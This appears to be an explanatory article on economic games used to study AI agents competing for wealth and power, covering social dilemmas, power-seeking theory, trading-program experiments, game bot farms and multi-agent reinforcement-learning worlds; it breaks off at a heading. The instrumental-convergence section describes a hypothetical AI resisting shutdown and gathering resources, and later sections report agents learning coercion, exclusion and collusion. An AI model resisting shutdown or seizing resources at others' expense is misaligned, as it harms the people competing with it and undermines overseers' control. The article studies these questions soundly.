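# Economic games in which AI agents compete with people and each other for wealth and power

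## How an economic game works and what it can measure

An economic game has rules for producing, holding and transferring scarce resources, and a player's score depends at least partly on what they end up with. Monopoly is a familiar example. Economists have run much simpler games with volunteers for decades, for instance to see how much people take from a shared stock that regrows slowly. AI researchers now use economic games as testbeds, which are environments built or borrowed to observe how agents behave under controlled conditions. Some last a few minutes, while others are persistent worlds, which are online game worlds that keep running and retain their state when players leave.

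An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions over many steps toward a goal. The other players may be people, rival programs or copies of the agent. Earning more than copies of itself doesn't show that an agent can earn more than people.

Most agents in these games are either reinforcement-learning agents or language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It usually begins by acting at random and keeps whatever habits happen to earn reward. A language-model agent runs on a large language model that reads text, writes messages and calls tools to do things like place an order or send a payment. It starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before play begins, and with what the model learned from human writing about markets, bargaining and war. If a reinforcement-learning agent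 hoards, the reward is the obvious place to look for the reason. A language-model agent might hoard because of its prompt, its training text or simulation awareness, which is an agent's recognition, shown in its reasoning or words, that its situation is a test or simulation.

### Mixed motives and social dilemmas

Most economic games are what game theorists call mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. They fall between chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and a relay race, where teammates win or lose together. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want the deal to happen but disagree about the price. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same tension among AI agents working in a company, where they have to coordinate with each other while competing for limited resources,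 and each may gain by letting the others do the work.

A social dilemma is the sharpest version. Each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the standard conditions for two players who each either cooperate or defect. Call the payoff R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The game is a social dilemma if:

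- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so cooperating together beats being the only cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so the pair cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- either T > R (greed: defecting against a cooperator pays) or P > S (fear: defecting protects against a defector).

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear. The formal definition is a little wider than the everyday one because it includes Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a partner who is sure to cooperate. Real players are rarely equals, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the conditions so that they must hold for each player's own payoffs.

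Leibo and colleagues treated cooperation as a property of an agent's whole policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions, because no single action in a thousand-step game amounts to defecting. They sorted trained policies by how aggressive they were, played them against each other, and calculated the four payoffs from the results. If those payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma, the long game contains one.

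### An invented example

Three players, A, B and C, hold 10 units each. In each round, a player either works, which adds 2 units, or spends 1 unit to take 4 from another player. Taking therefore nets 3 units, 1 more than working.

| What happens | A | B | C | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: everyone works | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Round 1: A takes from B, the others work | 13 | 8 | 12 | 33 | 0.10 |
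| Round 2, after A's taking: B and C take from A, who works | 7 | 11 | 15 | 33 | 0.16 |
| Round 2, after A's taking: B and C take from each other, A works | 15 | 7 | 11 | 33 | 0.16 |
| Everyone works in both rounds | 14 | 14 | 14 | 42 | 0 |

(The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that is 0 when all hold the same and approaches 1 when one player holds everything.)

With only two players, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both work, each ends the round with 12, and if both take, each ends with 9. If only one takes, that player ends with 13 and the other with 8. All four inequalities hold, and greed and fear are both present.

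The third player makes the game interesting because it gives each player a choice of whom to take from. Taking earns 1 more than working whatever the others do, so B and C have a reason to take in round 2 in any case. The payoffs give them no reason to prefer one target, because 4 units from A are worth as much as 4 units from anyone else. If B and C both take from A, A finishes with 7, half the 14 that two rounds of honest work would have earned. If they take from each other, A finishes with 15 and has gained from the original theft. Taking is therefore profitable when the other players cannot coordinate, although deterring it does not require a full alliance. If B alone takes from A and C works, A finishes with 11, which is already less than 14. When B and C both take from A, C, whom nobody robbed, finishes with 15. This is more than C would earn in the peaceful game, which is one reason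 to be careful about interpreting punishment as a public service. Researchers have built richer games on this pattern, including the Junior High Game, in which players can give as well as take.

### Measuring wealth and power

Wealth means the resources or money a player holds in the game. A final balance measures it for one player. For a group, researchers usually report an average or a total together with the Gini coefficient, as in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which uses the standard formula:

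Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N² R̄)

Here Rᵢ is what player i holds, N is the number of players and R̄ is the average holding. After A's theft, the gaps between the players are 5, 4 and 1. The double sum counts each gap twice, which gives 20. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 11 = 198, so the coefficient is about 0.10.

The total and the Gini coefficient don't show who holds the wealth. The two versions of round 2 in the table have the same total and the same Gini coefficient, but A is the poorest player in one and the richest in the other. Low inequality can also accompany a bad outcome. In simulated games of sharing a common pool, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) found the lowest Gini coefficients after the pool had collapsed, when nobody got anything. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues concluded in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool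 resource appropriation* (2017) that no single number can track a game with mixed incentives. They reported four: efficiency (how much the group collects), equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient), sustainability (how late in the game players are still collecting) and peace (the share of time players spend in the game rather than knocked out by a rival).

Power is a player's ability to decide what other players can do or obtain, and a player can gain wealth without gaining power. In the invented game, A is richest after round 1 but no more powerful than before, since every player can leave another player 4 units worse off each round. Suppose the designer adds a rule that lets a player pay 5 units to bar another from working in the next round. Players could then use wealth to gain power, and a player who is ahead could turn that lead into a lasting advantage.

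Researchers look for signs of power that a balance sheet does not show. These include the share of a resource that a player controls, especially a resource the others cannot do without, and the ability to exclude or eliminate rivals. Perolat and colleagues tested exclusion directly by giving one of twelve agents a beam that removed a rival from play for 25 steps. That agent learned to hold a territory, moving over a smaller part of the map than the others and collecting more.

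Players can get ahead at others' expense through coercion, exploitation or collusion. Coercion is getting resources or compliance by force, exclusion or threat rather than voluntary exchange, as in A's theft. Exploitation is gaining at another player's expense through deception, dependence or a weakness in that player's strategy, and it may look like ordinary trade to an observer. Collusion is an agreement between competitors to fix prices or divide a market, and a group that does this is a cartel. Unlike the other two, collusion requires the agents to cooperate successfully. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists it separately from conflict because the failure in a market is that sellers cooperate when they should compete.

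### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather both

Interest in these games comes partly from an older argument about AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published in 2009, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with chess as they do with nearly everything, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid hurting others in the process.

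In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. He added a qualification that is important for games, which is that an agent competing with others of similar power may lose more than it gains by taking more resources. He thought the strategic complications were poorly understood.

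Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They defined the power of a position as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best total reward the agent could get starting from position s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot affect it. E averages over many possible goals. Suppose each position's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one position forever, and that position is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two positions gets 2/3 on average, so having the choice adds 1/6.

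The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" goals, where "most" is judged by counting the ways to shuffle any given set of rewards among positions. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything available in another branch, plus more, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is a very small branch, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

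The result holds only under strict conditions. The environment must be finite and fully observable, the agent must play perfectly, and the branches must have the right symmetry. The model has only one decision-maker. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents will pile up resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

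Philosophers have since argued over how much all this predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also objects to counting shuffles, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. And if a designer replaced the single shutdown position with a huge network of harmless, interconnected ones, the same counting would predict that most agents rush into it and stay. This seems a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does less to weaken the modest claim that power is useful.

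Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends roughly that modest claim. He proves, without Turner's assumptions about how rewards add up over time, that power is a convergent goal in several senses, but also that many choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The idea is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other good options. He also notes that agents can have power without competing for it. If each friend in a group would defer to anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, they all have complete power over the toppings. Once agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power begins to limit another's.

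So the theory is weakest when several agents of similar strength want the same scarce things, which is the situation an economic game creates.

### Ability, tendency and the effect of the rules

Suppose an agent playing A takes from B. This might show at least three things. It might show an ability to find the profitable move and carry it out. It might show a tendency to take when the agent could do otherwise. Or it might mostly show the effect of the rules, under which taking earned 3 and working earned 2.

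The invented game makes the last possibility easy to check. If the cost of taking rises from 1 to 3, taking nets 1 while working still nets 2. A short script that always picks the larger payoff would take under the old rule and work under the new one, without any desire for other people's property. An agent that keeps taking under the new rule is more informative, because it now earns less than it would by working, though it may just be bad at arithmetic.

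Perolat and colleagues found something similar with trained agents. They ran their game on four maps that differed in how easily an agent could keep others away from a patch of food, and inequality rose on the maps where exclusion was possible. The increase came from the layout rather than from greedier agents. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose studying such effects systematically by changing one rule at a time, such as how many actions an agent may choose from or how often the platform audits it. They also warn that rules strict enough to suppress the agents' autonomy will suppress the behaviour the experiment was meant to reveal.

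Testing an agent's ability and testing its tendencies require different experiments. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what models can do in principle from what agents do in practice. To test ability, an experimenter can tell the agent to win by any means the rules allow and see how far it gets. Success shows that the agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may have the ability and not have used it. To test tendencies, the experimenter should give neutral instructions, repeat the game many times and offer a real alternative to the behavior being studied, so that the agent could also do well by working or trading.

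Scoring makes it harder to connect a game with the argument about power, which concerns agents that gather resources as a means to something else. If an agent is told that its score is its final balance, then gathering wealth is the task, and an agent that gets rich is following instructions. Better evidence would come from an agent that has some other job, such as keeping a shop's customers happy, and accumulates far more than the job requires. Even when the score is money, the means an agent picks can be informative, for example when it shuts a rival out although an honest trade would have earned as much.

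## Programs that traded against people, 1980 to 2016

The two-player version of the invented game is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other over many rounds. People wrote the programs but did not play, so the tournaments show how written strategies fare against each other. A negotiation competition in 2026 copied the format.

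*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Every entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The entry with the highest average score won. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and its games lasted 200 rounds each, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

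Tit for tat won the tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first round 5 to 0, draws the other 199, and finishes behind by 199 points to 204. It can never outscore an opponent within a game, because it defects only in reply to a defection. But it earned 600 points from every opponent that cooperated throughout, while two programs that always defect earn 200 each when they play each other.

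Players in the first tournament knew how long a game would last, which gave them a reason to defect in the final round, when nobody could retaliate. Axelrod hid the length in the second tournament, which drew 63 entries, many from people who had read about the first. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to beat its opponent, and it was simple enough for others to understand.

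Reruns of the second tournament give some idea of how much of this was luck. Knight and colleagues ran its surviving entries against each other 25,000 times (the code for the first tournament is lost). Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent is worth cooperating with, won 31%. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, and its code contains a bug that may have affected the 1980 result.

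The field also suited tit for tat. Entries cooperated 75% of the time on average, since many entrants had designed theirs to get along with the previous winner. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance that any move would come out as its opposite, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. One accidental defection between two copies of tit for tat starts a chain of alternating retaliation, in which each scores an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The 1980 entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors. In a field of 272 strategies without these errors, most of the top places went to strategies that a computer had trained by trial and error. These cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents, so Axelrod's advice against envy seems suited to fields of mostly cooperative programs.

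People respond to tit for tat much as programs do. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments in which people played against computer players. In the early Prisoner's Dilemma studies, people cooperated more with programs that returned their cooperation than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate or with other people. In a later experiment, people cooperated more when there was a 50% chance that their partner was a tit-for-tat program than when all partners were human.

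### The IBM trading experiment

In 2001 a team at IBM put people and programs into the same market for the first time. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, used the type of auction that most large financial exchanges run. The economist Vernon Smith had turned it into a laboratory game four decades earlier. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter makes each player a buyer or a seller and gives each a private limit price. A buyer may not pay more than the limit, and a seller may not accept less.
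2. When the clock starts, any buyer can announce a bid and any seller can announce an asking price, at any time and without an auctioneer.
3. New bids usually have to be higher than the best bid so far, and new asking prices lower than the best one so far.
4. A trade happens when someone accepts the best price on the other side.
5. When the period ends, unsold goods and unspent money vanish, and the experimenter deals out new ones.

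A player's surplus is the difference between their limit price and the trade price. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review that the UK government commissioned in 2011, gives the example of a buyer with a limit of $1.50 and a seller with a limit of $0.20. If they trade at $1.00, the buyer gains $0.50 and the seller gains $0.80.

Suppose $1.00 is also the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Researchers calculate a player's efficiency by dividing what the player earned by what the player would have earned if every trade had taken place at that price. At $1.00, both players score 100%. If the seller is hasty and accepts $0.70, the seller's surplus falls to $0.50, or 62.5% of the benchmark, and the buyer's rises to $0.80, or 160%. The pair still gains $1.30 in total. A player can therefore score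 above 100%, but only if someone else trades at a price worse for them than the equilibrium price.

IBM's programs used versions of two published strategies, neither of which was designed to beat people. One of them, Zero-Intelligence-Plus (ZIP), applies a profit margin to its limit price and keeps adjusting the margin. A ZIP seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% offers to sell at $2.20. If a trade takes place below a ZIP buyer's bid, the buyer widens its margin and bids less next time. If sellers are getting more than it has offered, it narrows its margin and bids more.

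The other strategy, named GD after Gjerstad and Dickhaut, estimates the chance that each possible price will lead to a trade. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, give the formula for a buyer considering a bid of p:

f(p) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG)

TBL is the number of recent bids at p or lower that sellers accepted, AL is the number of asking prices at p or lower, and RBG is the number of bids at p or higher that failed. The program multiplies this chance by the profit it would make and picks the price with the highest product. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $1.50 considers bidding $1.10, and at that price TBL is 5, AL is 3 and RBG is 2. The chance is 8/10, and the expected profit is 0.8 × $0.40 = $0.32. A bid of $1.00 with an even chance of success would have an expected profit of only $0.25.

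Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) report six sessions in which six people and six programs traded, and one session with twelve people and no programs. In five of the mixed sessions, the programs became active about once a second, and whenever anyone made a quote or a trade. In the sixth, they stayed inactive for about five seconds at a time, and only a trade could activate them sooner. Between 30% and 50% of trades were between a person and a program.

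The programs did better than the people in all six sessions. According to Foresight, their average surplus was 41% higher (10,381 against 7,358). Their efficiency was only about 17% higher (102.6% against 87.6%). Dividing surplus by efficiency suggests that the programs could have expected roughly 10,100 at equilibrium prices and the people only 8,400. So the programs seem to have started with better limit prices, and 17% is probably the fairer measure of how much better they traded.

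Das and colleagues had not expected the gap, nor had they expected prices in the mixed markets to stay far from equilibrium. In earlier experiments, markets of only people or only programs had been almost perfectly efficient, and their prices had settled near equilibrium.

### How well the result held up

De Luca and Cliff were the first to repeat the experiment closely, a decade later. They again put six people against six programs, but gave each person the same limit prices as one of the programs, which removes the doubt about unequal starting positions. They ran nine sessions with 54 people, none of whom had traded professionally. Each session had ten three-minute rounds, and the two most successful people won cash bonuses. The programs earned about 20% more than the people on average. The gap was 9% for ZIP, 23% for a descendant of GD and 27% for a newer strategy called Adaptive Aggressive.

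People began to outperform the programs when researchers made the market more realistic by releasing units on a timer. In the earlier experiments, a trader received a new unit only after dealing with the last one. In *Why Robots Failed*, De Luca traces this reversal to two design details. The first was a bug that made the Adaptive Aggressive programs accept the other side's price whenever it came within 15% of their own side's best price, when the designer had intended 1%. With the correct setting, the programs won again. The second was that people could keep several orders open at once, while programs could manage only one. De Luca removed this restriction and ran 24 further sessions with 24 students in Madrid. People never outperformed the programs that could handle several orders.

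Foresight concluded that the programs' advantage came mainly from speed and perhaps also from the artificial set-up. In *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Cartlidge and Cliff found that fast programs came to trade mostly with each other. That would leave people with fewer trading partners even if nobody meant to exclude them.

Grossklags and Schmidt tested a much simpler program with 108 people in 18 markets. Players traded shares in five imaginary firms, and a bank would always buy or sell a bundle of one share in each for 100 units of currency. When the five shares together cost less than 100, the program bought them and sold the bundle to the bank. When they sold for more than 100, it bought a bundle from the bank and sold the shares. This is exploitation in the sense used here because the program profited from other players' pricing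 mistakes, though it involved no deception. The market was less efficient than one without the program when people did not know about it, but prices moved closer to the shares' true values when they did.

These results don't show that programs were generally better than people at economic games. March found that people often learned to exploit computer players, including some that adapted to them. In one experiment where sellers competed in a simulated market, people beat several learning programs but could not beat one that imitated successful behaviour. The IBM result suggests only that simple programs could outtrade inexperienced people in one fast, narrow kind of market. The programs chose only prices and timing, and could not talk, form alliances or take anything by force.

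Researchers also built harder markets for programs alone. A group at the University of Michigan organised the first Trading Agent Competition in 2000 and described it in *Agents & Automated Online Trading*. Each program acted as a travel agent, Greenwald and Stone explain in *Autonomous Bidding Agents*, and had 15 minutes to arrange trips for a group of clients by bidding in 28 auctions at once. Its score was the value of the trips to the clients minus what it had spent. A hotel room was worth little without a flight, yet a program had to decide how much to pay for one item before it knew whether it could get the others.

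### Bot farms in online games

Meanwhile, programs and people were mixing on a far larger scale in commercial online games, though nobody had planned this as an experiment. World of Warcraft, RuneScape and EVE Online (the last two later became research testbeds) have currencies that players earn through repetitive work such as killing monsters, fishing or mining. Some players would rather buy currency than do the work, so others gather it and sell it for real money, against the games' rules. People did much of this work at first. Richard Heeks, a development researcher at the University of Manchester, estimated in 2008 that about 400,000 people worked as "gold farmers", mostly in China, for an average of around $145 a month.

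A bot farm replaces these workers with scripts. The owner runs many accounts that repeatedly gather and sell, and moves the proceeds to a few accounts that hold the stock. A customer pays on a website and collects the currency inside the game.

An account's profit depends on how long it survives and on the price of the currency it gathers. In an invented example, an account costs $15 to set up and $0.50 a day to run, and gathers currency worth $2 a day. It earns $1.50 a day after running costs, so it breaks even after 10 days. If the game's operator bans it after 5 days, the owner loses $7.50, and if it survives for 30 days, the owner makes $30. The operator can therefore make such accounts unprofitable by banning them early enough, even if it can't prevent cheating permanently. A fall in the price of currency also reduces profit. If the price halves, the account earns $0.50 a day after running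 costs and needs 30 days to break even.

The effect on other players depends on what the bots gather. If they mine ore, ore becomes cheaper, which hurts people who mine and helps people who buy ore to make armour. If they kill monsters that drop newly created coins, the supply of money grows and scarce items become more expensive. Bots also crowd people out of the best gathering spots and use up computing capacity. In 2009 CCP, the company that runs EVE Online, banned more than 6,200 accounts in a campaign it called Unholy Rage. It reported that these were about 2% of active accounts but that processor use per player fell by about 30%.

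Other operators have published larger figures. Jagex, which runs RuneScape, said it banned about 1.5 million accounts on one day in October 2011. Blizzard suspended more than 100,000 World of Warcraft accounts in May 2015. Such counts are hard to interpret, because one person may run hundreds of accounts and can replace any that are banned. Operators often ban accounts in waves, because a script's author could work out from an immediate ban which behaviour had given the script away.

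In the winter of 2007 to 2008, Jagex also limited how unequal a trade between players could be, which made it hard to deliver currency to a customer but also stopped friends from giving each other presents. It lifted the limits in 2011 after players voted on them. Blizzard went to court against the maker of Glider, a World of Warcraft bot that had sold about 120,000 licences by 2008. A US appeals court ruled in 2010 that Glider's users had broken their contract with Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright. It still held the maker liable for helping them get around Blizzard's detection software.

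EVE Online introduced a legal alternative in 2008, and World of Warcraft did so in 2015. A player can buy a token from the operator for real money and sell it for game currency to another player, who can use it to pay for playing time. These tokens compete directly with the farms, but they also let people with more money outside the game buy wealth inside it.

A farm's scripts gather wealth because their owner wrote them to, and they would collect worthless flowers just as steadily. ZIP had slightly more freedom because it learned its own profit margin, but its designer fixed its goal and available moves. The trained strategies in the large Prisoner's Dilemma tournament had more freedom still. Their makers supplied a scoring rule and a search method, and the strategies learned to exploit weak opponents through training.

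## Agents that learned to gather, trade and fight, 2017 to 2022

The IBM programs started with a rule for setting prices, but from 2017 researchers trained agents that started with almost no built-in rules. These agents lived in small two-dimensional worlds, where they had to learn how to find food, deal with rivals and sometimes trade. Nearly all the players were programs. People took part in one experiment in 2020, but they played against each other under tax rates that an AI system had chosen.

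### How several agents learn in one world

Most of these worlds are Markov games, a standard model of several players who act at the same time. A Markov game consists of:

- states, each a full description of the world at one moment, such as where every player and every apple is;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the joint action (what all the players do at that step);
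- a separate reward for each player.

Players usually see only the part of the world near them. Each agent i learns to maximise its own expected total:

Vᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward at step t, which depends on the state sₜ and the joint action aₜ. As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now, and at 0.9 it is worth 0.07. Separate rewards make conflict possible. If every agent received the group's total instead, the game would be purely cooperative.

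Leibo and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that estimated Q(o, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a on seeing o. The agent kept correcting these estimates from a store of recent experience:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

The bracket compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward r that followed plus the best the agent now expects from its next observation, o′. The number α sets how far the estimate moves. Agents first acted entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% during training.

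The agents all learned at once, so a route to the apples could be safe for the first million steps and dangerous after a rival had learned to shoot. The agents did not reason about what their rivals were learning and treated them as a changing part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues therefore thought that their model covered only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

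### Gathering

In the Gathering game, two agents share a map with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and a new apple grows in the same spot after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

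Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples regrew and how long a removed agent stayed away. After training agents for 40 million steps in each setting, they measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired most where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time. Where apples were most plentiful, they regrew faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

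When the researchers worked out the payoffs between peaceful and aggressive agents, most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is an obvious motive for aggression, but fear played a part too. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

Changes to the agents also affected how much they fought. Agents with a higher γ were more aggressive, which makes sense because firing takes time now and brings apples later. Agents that learned from a larger store of experience were less aggressive, probably because practice helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive.

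Larger networks had the opposite effect in a companion game called Wolfpack, where they made agents more cooperative. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

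The beam was built into the rules, and agents had no way to talk, trade or agree to share. They learned when firing it was to their advantage. This is coercion, but it is hardly surprising, since the beam was their only tool for dealing with rivals. The more useful finding is that their use of the beam depended strongly on scarcity. Researchers still refer to the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, cites both the Gathering paper and the common-pool study by Perolat and colleagues.

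### Harvest, Cleanup and Melting Pot

Harvest and Cleanup put larger groups in the same kind of world. Harvest resembles the game that Perolat and colleagues used. Apples regrow faster near other apples, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and too much waste stops apples from growing in an orchard. Players earn nothing for cleaning the river and have to leave the orchard to do it.

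Harvest requires players to limit their picking, while Cleanup requires someone to do work that earns no direct reward. Suppose a spell of cleaning produces 10 extra apples, which five players share equally, and the cleaner could have picked 3 apples in the same time. Cleaning leaves the group 7 apples better off but the cleaner 1 apple worse off. The designers programmed how apples regrow and how the river gets polluted, but agents had to learn restraint or cleaning for themselves. Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to pick the patches bare and leave the river polluted.

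Agents that train together can do well only because they are used to each other. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, tests for this by putting trained agents in unfamiliar situations, including with partners they did not train with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) describe more than 80 test scenarios in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Writing so many by hand would be slow, so the designers used reinforcement learning to produce some of the other players. A new set of players makes a new test because the agent being tested has to deal with their behavior. The tests revealed weaknesses that were not visible in the agents' training scores.

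Not every study that uses Melting Pot runs these tests. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tested a way for agents to communicate, trained and evaluated them only on the original games. It also rewarded each agent for the group's total instead of its own, which removed the conflict of interest. Its results therefore show how well teammates coordinated, but little about how agents treat rivals. Language models have since played versions of shared-resource games in which they can discuss how much each player should take.

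### Neural MMO

*Neural MMO* takes its name and basic design from massively multiplayer online games such as RuneScape. *Neural MMO* (2019) describes the original version, in which many agents appear at the edge of a computer-generated map and have to find food and water to survive. They can also attack each other. In early experiments, agents trained in large populations beat agents trained in small ones. Agents that did not share a neural network settled into different niches, which reduced competition between them.

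The designers kept adding to the economy. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes skills that improve with use, so agents that forage a lot can gather and carry more. It also presents combat as a way to steal resources and reduce the number of competitors. The version described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) had equipment, trade and computer-controlled characters that agents could defeat for gold. From step 240, a fog closed in on the map. Because such a fog pushes survivors together, heavy fighting late in a game would be weak evidence of how agents behave when they have room to avoid each other.

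In *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), agents could also practise professions and sell goods to each other on a global market. Each entrant in the competition controlled 8 of the 128 agents and scored points by completing tasks, so wealth was useful only as a means of completing them.

According to *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), the rules also let strong fighters monopolize regions rich in resources, while agents that move well can live by foraging and use magic to keep attackers at a distance. This describes what the combat system allows and doesn't show how often trained agents did these things. Combat, skills and the market are built in, and agents have to learn when to use them. A report on the last of these competitions, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, was published in 2025. By 2026, some researchers were using commercial online games as testbeds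 instead.

### How agents learned to barter

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents that begin by acting at random could discover trade. Economics textbooks assume that people know how to trade, but these agents start without any knowledge that there are other players or that those players want anything.

The game Fruit Market has ten players on a map of apple and banana trees. Half are Apple Farmers, who pick apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half are Banana Farmers, whose skills and rewards are reversed. Every harvest yields two pieces of fruit. Players lose a little of their score when they move and more when they go hungry.

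An Apple Farmer earns 2 points by eating the two apples it harvests. It could earn 16 points by eating two bananas, but getting them by waiting at a banana tree would take 20 steps on average. If it swaps its two apples for two bananas, it earns the same 16 points with far less waiting.

To trade, a player announces an offer, such as one apple for two bananas, with up to three pieces of fruit on each side. If two players within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit automatically, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving any in return. When several partners are available, the game gives priority to the more generous offers.

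Johanson and colleagues trained populations of 16 agents, each with its own network, for an average of 800 million steps per agent. The agents first produced fruit for themselves, then learned to gather the fruit they were good at harvesting and trade it for the fruit they liked. The game had no money, so the researchers measured the price of an apple in bananas. When they changed how common the trees were or how much the fruit was worth, production, consumption and prices mostly changed as expected from textbook economics. Doubling the number of apple trees helped the Banana Farmers, who like apples, much more than the Apple Farmers, who harvested them.

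The most interesting results came from a map with an apple-rich region on one side, a banana-rich region on the other and a mixed region between them. Prices came to depend on which fruit was plentiful nearby. Some agents then became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to another region to sell at a higher price. They earned more this way than by growing and selling fruit. Nobody had programmed a merchant role, and it could not have been profitable until other agents had learned to trade and created the price gap.

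In another experiment, the researchers added a trading post that never ran out of fruit and always traded at a fixed price. When they put it in the middle of the map, every agent adopted its price, even when two agents traded with each other. When they moved it beyond the trees, its influence soon faded. At the most remote location, where the post offered three bananas for an apple, a few agents made the journey to sell there, but the rest traded with each other at about one for one. The post had power over prices only while it was convenient to reach. The designers supplied its endless stock, so the experiment shows how much influence such a position gives, but not whether an agent could gain that position.

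Trade was fragile. An agent that has learned to eat fruit tends to eat everything it picks, which leaves it nothing to offer. When the researchers raised the penalty for moving from 0.25 to 1 point per tile, agents hardly traded unless a trading post was there to help them learn. An older type of agent mostly earned the lowest possible score. The agents also failed to develop sensible trading under other mechanisms, including one where they had to drop fruit or hand it over themselves. Their trading therefore depended heavily on the automatic swap, which also ruled out theft.

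Language-model agents have since made much of this easy, but they are poorly suited to showing how trade could start from nothing because they were trained on human writing.

### The AI Economist

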